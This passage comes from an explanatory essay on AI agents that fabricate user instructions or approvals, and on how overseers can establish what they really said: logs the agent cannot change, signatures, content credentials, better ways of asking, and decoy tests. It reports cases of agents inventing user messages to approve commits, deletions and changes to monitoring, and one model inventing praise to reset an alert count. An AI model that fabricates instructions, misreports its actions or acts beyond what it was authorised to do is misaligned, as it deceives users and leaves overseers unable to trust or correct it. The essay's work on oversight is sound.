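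*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes similar experiences from other users. One user's agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive AI chip) and then said the user had given the instruction. Another agent asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as approval to save the changes. Some readers replied that people shouldn't give agents so much access. Dwyer says this misses the point, because he had learned what kinds of mistakes to expect and this was a different kind. I think both are right, because less access would limit the damage but wouldn't make the record of who said what any more accurate.

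Two users describe in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* how they left agents to monitor the training of AI models. The agents wrote messages to themselves and labelled them as the user's. In some of these messages, the agents asked for a change to the monitoring, which they then made. In a comment, a third person describes an agent that asked whether to save its work, answered "Yes, please commit" in the user's name and added a request to change a default setting. The user interrupted to say "I didn't type that". The agent agreed and said it hadn't changed anything.

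These invented messages are mostly things a user might well say next, as you would expect from language models, which generate text by predicting what is likely to follow. This is a problem for confirmation requests, because this kind of error tends to produce the false instructions that are hardest to reject as implausible.

Deliberate fabrication is harder to document, because it depends on whether the model in some sense knew that the words weren't the user's. The closest cases are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. In one, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. The user had sent some kind of approval after the model mentioned the deletion, so the model may have been embellishing a real message. In another, the user had said only "post", but the model told a second agent, in the user's name,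 that the user had written a review and wanted it posted. The model's written reasoning suggests it knew the message was its own. An automatic check blocked the message.

Neither case looks like a plot against the user, since Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task, and its monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. But the overseer faces much the same problem whatever the motive. The main difference is that a system that fabricates an instruction on purpose can choose one the overseer is likely to accept.

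### Why agents confuse themselves with their users

The clearest explanation from a developer concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user's post from May 2026, reports that the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, offered several options and then responded to a message choosing option B that the user hadn't sent. Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The program sometimes prompted the model to continue a reply as if it had been interrupted, when it was already complete. The model also sometimes repeated the markers that frame a user's message, and the program didn't neutralize them, so the model's own text could look like a message from the user.

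Dwyer likewise guessed that the software around the model was mislabelling the model's internal reasoning as the user's. He later reported doubts, because people had seen the same thing with other companies' models and programs. It also seemed to happen more when a conversation approached the maximum length the model could handle, which would fit a problem in the model itself.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that language models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, even when it is labeled as coming from someone else. So a model that has written a sentence in the user's manner could plausibly later treat it as the user's. Ye and colleagues mainly studied text written by outsiders, so applying their finding to Dwyer's case is an inference.

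Missing information may be another trigger. According to yurukusa (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes made up the results it had expected when Claude Code cancelled several operations at once, and in one reported case it also made up a user instruction. In spoken conversations, open-source speech models made disproportionately more errors when a different person spoke in the second turn, according to *VoxPrivacy* (2026). An agent in a shared office might therefore attribute one colleague's request to another, although the test didn't measure that directly.

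These explanations probably describe several faults that look alike to the user. Fixing one wouldn't fix the others. Users reported the problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and again with Opus 4.7 in May and Opus 4.8 by early June.

Anthropic found that Fable 5.1, its September model, invented inputs less often than earlier models but still did so. When someone asked it to count how many alerts in a row had gone without a human response, it made up a user's name and a message from that user, "well done Claude!", and reset the count. Anthropic's monitoring found erratic behavior of this general kind in fewer than 0.001% of completions (single responses by the model), and workarounds such as the invented approval in fewer than 0.01%. The second limit allows up to 100 cases per million completions, and it leaves out any that the monitoring missed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable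 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer model in November, and the reports about Fable 5.1 can't show whether the newer model still invents inputs.

Asking the agent who wrote a message doesn't settle who did. Dwyer's agent insisted that he had written it, while the agent that wrote "Yes, please commit" backed down at once. Either answer may be wrong. Wu ran a version of the swapped-choice experiment on 15 language models, calmly telling each that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine models almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. But when Wu described the choice correctly and pushed the models to change it, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. These were older models, and they were judging the quality of responses rather than who wrote a message. Even so, an agent that says "you're right, that wasn't you" may only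 be responding to pressure.

### How much a "yes" adds

The value of a confirmation can be worked out from three numbers. Let p be the share of records that are false, a the share of false records that overseers accept, and b the share of true records that they accept. Then the share of false records among those they confirm is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

For illustration, we assume p = 2% and b = 98%, though nobody has measured either figure for instructions to agents. We borrow three values of a from the experiments on altered records: 91% for swapped choices between AI responses, 39% for altered answers about a kidnapping film, and 10% for altered answers about people's own misconduct.

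Of 10,000 records, 200 are then false and 9,800 are true. The overseer confirms 9,604 of the true ones and rejects the other 196.

| False records accepted (a) | Number accepted, out of 200 | Share false among confirmed records | Share false among rejected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 182 | 1.9% | 8% |
| 39% | 78 | 0.8% | 38% |
| 10% | 20 | 0.2% | 48% |

When a is 91%, asking the overseer reduces the share of false records only from 2% to 1.9%, so confirmation adds almost nothing to the records' original 98% accuracy. When a is 39%, asking removes more than half of the false records, and when a is 10%, it removes nine tenths.

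The last column shows that even the most alert of these overseers is wrong slightly more often than right when they say "that wasn't me", because true records are so much more common than false ones. An agent that treated every "no" as proof of an error would undo a lot of work that people had asked for. A "no" is still a good reason to look further. In the first row, it raises the chance that the record is false from 2% to about 8%.

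A "yes" multiplies the odds that a record is false by a/b, which is about 0.93, 0.40 or 0.10 in the three cases. If overseers accept false records as readily as true ones, a/b is 1 and a "yes" provides no evidence, however rare false records are. Someone who judges only by plausibility will accept both at nearly the same rate whenever the false instructions are as plausible as the real ones.

The share of records that are false before confirmation also matters a great deal. An agent has little reason to ask about an instruction that is clearly on record, so overseers probably see an unusually large share of doubtful ones. If 20% of the records they see are false, the shares of confirmed records that are false rise to 18.8%, 9.0% and 2.5%.

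The three values of a come from very different tasks and aren't a forecast. Combining them with an assumed b is also a little artificial. The alibi experiment measured both a and b for the same people, and its final figures (a = 69%, b = 97%) give 1.4% when p is 2%.

### How often users approve what agents ask

The nearest evidence from real work is about people approving an agent's next action, not confirming a past instruction. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published both figures to argue for replacing these requests with its automatic checker.

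If 97% of requests were harmless, a careful user would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people aren't paying attention. Measuring how well people notice bad requests requires planting some, and Anthropic hired a research company to do that. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment, where each received a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

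The study doesn't seem to report how often these testers approved harmless commands. If they did so 97% of the time, like ordinary users, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, with a very strong bias towards approval (c ≈ −1.5). They would then have been able to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones to some extent, but seldom acted on it. The fall from 17% to 5% could mean that they became worse at noticing danger or just more willing to approve commands. Testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to get through 50 requests, in which case part of the fall would come from slower testers stopping earlier.

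The testers weren't working on their own projects, and nothing they cared about could break. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. I would guess people protecting their own work would do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do very much better for routine approval to be a reliable check.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that agents presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. A plan gives users something to compare with their goals. Plans are also more often a matter of taste, so users probably rejected some of them without having spotted a mistake. Still, the difference suggests that overseers may think harder about a statement like "you wanted to move everything to the new server and then remove the old copies" than about a single command.

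An approval in a log may not match any decision the user could remember. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set standing rules that let certain commands run without asking. Since August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automatic checker by default, so the user never sees many of the requests. If an agent later asks the user to confirm an approval, the user may have approved only a general setting months ago.

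### How overseers differ from people in experiments

Overseers know what they are trying to achieve, whereas many participants in the experiments on altered records had only a slight preference for one response or one face. So when a false instruction conflicts with something the overseer cares about, as Dwyer's did, I expect *a* to be nearer 10% than 91%.

Overseers can also check the consequences of an agent's actions by looking at the published article or finding out whether the backups still exist, whereas participants couldn't go back to see which face they had chosen. This helps overseers catch harmful actions, but it doesn't show who asked for them, because a missing backup is equally consistent with an instruction the person forgot and one the agent invented.

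However, overseers often have more to keep track of. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four agents working at once and checks on them when needed. This is a customer story that the vendor chose, and other people may work differently. But running several agents at once probably adds to the confusion that a single long session can cause.

Agents also tend to ask for confirmation long after they receive an instruction, since they have little reason to ask about a message that came a minute ago. Weeks later, the overseer may remember the project well but hardly remember the individual messages.

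The biggest difficulty is that most false instructions would probably fit the overseer's aims. An agent that misreads a summary or answers its own question is usually still working on its assigned task. The resulting instruction may be wrong only in scope or timing, for example "all the backups" instead of "the backups from last year", or "now" instead of "after the migration". Participants in the alibi experiment hardly ever noticed changes of timing. Knowing their own goals doesn't help overseers much in spotting such errors, because either version could serve the same goal.

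Laboratory rates could therefore be too high for instructions that go against the overseer's wishes and too low for ones that fit them. A single average for *a* would hide this difference, because an overseer might reject nearly every absurd instruction in a test and still accept most of the plausible errors that occur in practice.

### What a mistaken "yes" does afterwards

Wrongly confirming an instruction can also change what the overseer later remembers, as accepting an altered answer seems to have done in the experiments on memory blindness. Wu also cites research in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and reversing their answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote. These effects don't always appear, and nobody seems to have tested them with instructions to an agent.

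If they do carry over, an overseer who wrongly says "yes, I asked for the backups to be deleted" may later remember asking. If the overseer also explains why, perhaps to a colleague, the added detail could strengthen the false memory, as it can with imagined childhood events. The overseer's memory of the instructions would then be less reliable than before the agent asked, even though the overseer would be more confident in it.

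This makes repeated confirmation less useful than it looks. With p = 2%, b = 98% and a = 39% as before, two confirmations would reduce the share of false records to about 0.3% if an overseer's second answer were independent of the first. If everyone who said "yes" the first time says it again, the share stays at 0.8%, no matter how often the agent asks. The second assumption is probably closer to the truth, since the overseer sees the same plausible wording again and now remembers having confirmed it.

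The mistake also changes the record. Before asking for confirmation, the agent had only its own note that the overseer wanted the backups deleted, and now it also has a genuine message from the overseer saying so. Anyone who investigates later, including the overseer, will find that message and may reasonably take it as evidence of the original instruction, although the agent's question prompted it.

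## How to establish what was said without relying on recognition

The best way to establish what an overseer said is to save an exact copy when they say it, somewhere the agent can't change it. A digital signature can show which key approved the text, and marks in a recording can sometimes show where it came from. If no good record exists, the agent has to ask, and some ways of asking work better than others. Researchers have tested many of these methods in some form, but none of the tests seems to involve people confirming their past instructions to an agent, so we can only infer how well the methods would work for that.

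### Logs the agent can't change

Suppose an overseer types an instruction about backups. The program that receives the message saves the exact text, the time and the channel it came through before passing it to the agent. The agent can read these entries but has no permission to write or delete them. If it later needs to know what the overseer wanted, it looks up the message.

A log of incoming messages shows which text arrived, when, and through which channel. It has to save each message before the model gets it. When Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks as if the user had typed them, a log copied from the conversation would have repeated the mistake. Even a good log can't show whether the user, someone else at the keyboard, or an agent controlling the user's computer typed a message.

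A log is more convincing if outsiders can check that nobody has altered it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes such a log for agents. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code calculated from that entry's data. If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Someone who controls the whole log could hide an edit by recalculating all the later hashes. To expose this, the system also publishes a single hash for each batch of entries on a public blockchain, where the log's owner can't change it.

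In tests on artificial workloads, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry without false alarms. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events cost $2.30. The perfect detection rate is expected, since hashes are designed to expose changes. Getting true and complete information into the log is harder. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't guarantee that every event reaches the log, or that new entries are true once an attacker controls the computer.

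The system might also fail to record what the user asked for. Its record of each action includes what the agent proposed, whether a person approved it and what ran. But the "intent" field contains the agent's proposed action, not the user's request, so a log for checking instructions would also need the user's messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs and let users inspect what it did on their behalf.

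The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since the log contains everything a person has told the agent. The flight recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so an auditor can be given access to three events and not the rest. This protection fails if someone obtains the key for a whole batch. A long log of someone's messages would also be very useful for imitating their writing, which is a reason to let the agent look up single entries rather than read the entire history.

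### Records of who wrote what

A log of messages shows what the overseer sent, but not who drafted it or had the idea. For writing done with AI, Zindulka and colleagues recommend revision histories that mark which passages came from a person and which from an AI, with notes on where the ideas came from. Teachers could ask for such a history with each piece of work. In a University of Bayreuth press release, the team says it is unrealistic to expect students to report their AI use from memory. Their experiment didn't test whether keeping a history solves the problem.

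Several writing tools already record how a text was written. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that logs typing, pasting and help from its built-in AI, then issues a signed certificate. The paper compares it with seven other products, including Turnitin Clarity and Grammarly Authorship. All seven could replay how a text developed, but the researchers found no sign in the products' public documentation that a signature protected the results from later changes.

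These tools record how text got into the document, but not always where it came from. If someone reads an AI's answer on their phone and types it out, the log will correctly show that they typed it. Humanly's detector checks keystroke rhythm for signs of automated typing, but a person copying by hand types with a human rhythm.

In a survey of 30 writers and 30 people who inspected certificates, some of the writers were also uneasy about such detailed recording. Writers gave the approach an average of 3.73 out of 5. The inspectors gave it 4.36 on a different set of questions, about fairness and trust.

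An agent's log could record whether the user typed each instruction, edited one the agent suggested, or approved the agent's suggestion with a click. This would help because users may later remember the agent's suggestions as their own.

### Signing an instruction

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The user keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The agent needs only the public key, so it can verify the user's signatures but can't produce them.

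This toy version uses very small numbers. The user signs "Archive the old backups", and the record later reads "Delete the old backups". To calculate the hash, we number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, add them up, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. The letters of the original add up to 203, which leaves a remainder of 5.

The private key is 7. To sign, the user's device raises the hash to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

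5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves 14

The signature is 14. The public key is 3, so anyone can recover the signed hash by raising the signature to the third power:

14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5

The checker then calculates the hash of the text in the record and compares the two.

| | Original record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Archive the old backups | Delete the old backups |
| Sum of the letters | 203 | 188 |
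| Hash of the text | 5 | 23 |
| Hash recovered from the signature | 5 | 5 |
| Result | Valid | Invalid |

The agent can't repair the altered record, because it would need the private key to sign a hash of 23. (With numbers this small, anybody could work out the private key, and many different sentences have the same hash. Real systems use enormous numbers to make both attacks impractical.)

The signed text should also include the date, a serial number and the name of the agent it is for. Otherwise an agent could find a genuine signed instruction from January and present it again in June. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites work by Lan and colleagues that addresses this problem in agent payments by making each authorization valid only once.

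A missing signature helps show that an instruction is fake only if the agent accepts no unsigned instructions. If people sign only some of their instructions, an unsigned one may still be real.

### What a signature doesn't show

A valid signature shows that someone used the private key on exactly this text. It doesn't show who used the key, so the key should be on a device or in a program that the agent can't operate. The signature also doesn't show that the person read the text or meant it.

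Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, tested how well people understand what they sign. People who had used cryptocurrency wallets chose whether to sign each of six simulated requests. Half saw a copy of a standard wallet screen. The others also saw a plain-language explanation and a colored risk label. The table averages the two low-risk requests and the two high-risk ones, which were a phishing attempt and a request for unlimited access to the person's funds. A negative c means people leaned towards signing.

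| Screen | Low-risk requests signed | High-risk requests signed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 35% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| With explanation and label | 89% | 14% | 2.3 | −0.1 |

(The paper gives 128 participants, but its percentages and statistical tests fit about 103.)

With the standard screen, people signed about a third of the dangerous requests and refused two fifths of the low-risk ones, so their signatures were poor evidence that they had understood. The explanations helped a great deal without making people more reluctant to sign overall. But participants mentioned the risk label most often, and some may simply have followed it. One participant pointed out that a wrong explanation would be worse than none. This is a particular concern if the agent requesting the signature also writes the explanation.

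### Signed mandates and delegation in late 2026

Companies have done more to put signed instructions into practice for payments than for anything else. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies how an AI agent can prove that it has permission to buy something. The agent prepares a "mandate", a record of what the user authorizes. A separate program, which must not use a language model, shows the mandate to the user and gets it signed. The mandate contains a hash of the merchant's final order, so the hash no longer matches if anyone changes the order.

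If the user won't be present for the purchase, they sign a set of limits in advance. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key, and the merchant checks that the purchase is within those limits. This can prove that the user allowed purchases of that kind, but not that they saw the one the agent made. The specification also lets merchants rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's credential, in which case the evidence is only as reliable as the provider.

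AP2 says the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user "saw", but they are really evidence of what a properly working program displayed. The wallet experiment suggests this can be quite different from what the user took in.

Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, and Mastercard has contributed a related system called Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines what the user consented to and Verifiable Intent proves it. Standardization is unfinished, and EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agent payments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give companies handling a payment access to information about what the consumer authorized.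 Agents are already making purchases, but Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, says in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that how to confirm who is behind them is still unresolved.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that let a website check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents and what that person allows it to do. At present, agents often log in as the user, so the website's records don't show whether the person or the agent acted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that identify both the person and the agent.

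These credentials mostly prove permission, and an agent with permission to delete backups may never have been instructed to. Some newer proposals come closer to recording an instruction. SUDP, a system described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), ties the user's approval to a standardized description of a single operation. Signing every instruction this way would be tedious, so it makes most sense for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

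### Watermarks and content credentials

If an agent plays a clip as evidence of what someone said, one of the two main ways to check where the clip came from is to look for a watermark. This is a pattern in the sound that people can't hear but a matching detector can find. Some voice generators add one to everything they produce, so finding it is good evidence that a clip is synthetic, though the person may still have typed the words.

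A missing watermark is much weaker evidence. Suppose an overseer has 100 real recordings and 100 clones, and the detector finds a watermark in 60 of the clones and in none of the real recordings. Of the 140 clips with no detected watermark, 40 are clones. That is 29%, down from 50% before the test, but still far too high to conclude that an unmarked clip is real. If whoever made the clones chose a generator that adds no watermark, the overseer learns nothing from the test.

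Watermarks can also disappear by accident. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) reports that no watermark survived every type of processing tested. Neural codecs, which use AI to compress audio, were especially effective at removing watermarks while the speech still sounded fine, so a phone or messaging app that uses one could erase a watermark. Newer methods may hold up better. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports promising resistance to codecs that the system was not trained on.

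Content credentials are signed information attached to a file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the main standard, C2PA, in which a camera or program lists where a file came from, how someone edited it and whether AI was involved, then signs the list. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard guarantees only that software can detect changes to the credentials and to certain parts of the file. Whether the information was true to begin with depends on who signed it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) goes further and says the standard can assure people that the information is accurate, but the narrower account fits better with what signatures can do.

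Credentials are also easy to lose, because re-encoding a file removes them and many websites strip them from uploads. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests adding a watermark that points to the credentials, so that people can recover them.

A missing credential would be suspicious only if every genuine file had one. That is unrealistic across the internet, but an organization could manage it within its own systems. If its software signed every recording of an overseer as soon as it was made, the agent could treat any unsigned clip as doubtful. But an organization that could do this could simply keep the original recordings in a protected log.

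### Better ways to ask

When no reliable record exists, the agent could start with an open question, such as "What did you tell me to do with the old backups?" It should save the answer before showing its own version, so that a mistake in that version can't influence what the overseer says. If the overseer mentions something the question left out, such as that the backups should go to an archive first, this is better evidence than a "yes" to the agent's version. If the overseer remembers nothing, this is only weak evidence that the instruction was never given, because people forget many ordinary instructions.

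The agent should also ask soon, since people noticed far fewer changes to their own written statements after a month than after two days. The best time is probably right after the instruction, when the agent can repeat what it understood. Even then, an overseer who isn't paying attention could miss a mistake.

The agent should show the original wording, if available, rather than a summary. Zindulka and colleagues found that people remembered who wrote a sentence better than who had the idea. They think this is because the test showed the sentences word for word but not the ideas, though they didn't test this explanation by varying what people saw. A summary can also turn a passing remark into an instruction.

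These three suggestions come from research on memory, and nobody seems to have tried them with agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test. It had 80 volunteers each review 12 actions awaiting approval, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, and only the file's history shows that it contains the raw invoices.

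Each group of 20 people saw a different screen. In the table, a negative c means that people leaned towards approving.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Allowed actions approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 1.3 | −0.8 | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 1.4 | −0.6 | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's original restriction and a full history | 33% | 88% | 1.6 | −0.4 | 39 s |
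| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24% | 86% | 1.8 | −0.2 | 33 s |

The fuller screens seem to have made people better at spotting forbidden actions and more cautious in general. The restriction and the history appeared together, so the experiment can't show which helped. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Participants also didn't have to remember anything, since the restriction came from the scenario and not from their own past.

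At 50 requests a day, either of the last two screens would take roughly 15 to 20 minutes longer than the short description, and people might start to skim. Some of the checking can be automated. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that compares each action with the user's written restriction and the file's history. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When the system blocked any action that the monitor flagged or couldn't assess, the share of harmful actions that went through fell from 43% to 5% for one agent.

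### Testing overseers with decoys

An organization can measure how often its overseers accept false records by showing them decoys, which are instructions they certainly never gave. The new sentences in the memory test by Zindulka's team served a similar purpose. The test should also include real records, because otherwise an overseer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

A perfect score on a short test proves less than it seems to. Suppose an overseer rejects all 30 decoys. If their true rate of false acceptance were 10%, the chance of this happening would be

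0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

An overseer who accepts 9.5% of decoys still has about a 5% chance of rejecting 30 in a row, so a test with no acceptances in 30 can't rule out a true rate of nearly 10%. When an overseer accepts no decoys, dividing 3 by the number of decoys gives a rough upper limit on the true rate. To show that the rate is below about 1%, an overseer would have to reject 300 decoys in a row, which would take 3,000 requests if one in ten were a decoy.

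The decoys also have to resemble the plausible mistakes that agents make, because absurd instructions are easy to reject. People who know about the decoys may become more suspicious and reject more of their real instructions, so the results may not apply to an ordinary working day.

Decoys could also create false memories. The agent must never act on a decoy, and someone should tell the overseer about it soon afterwards. Telling the overseer may only partly correct a false memory, since some of the people who saw doctored clips in Nash and colleagues' experiment still couldn't pick out both false actions after learning about the trick.
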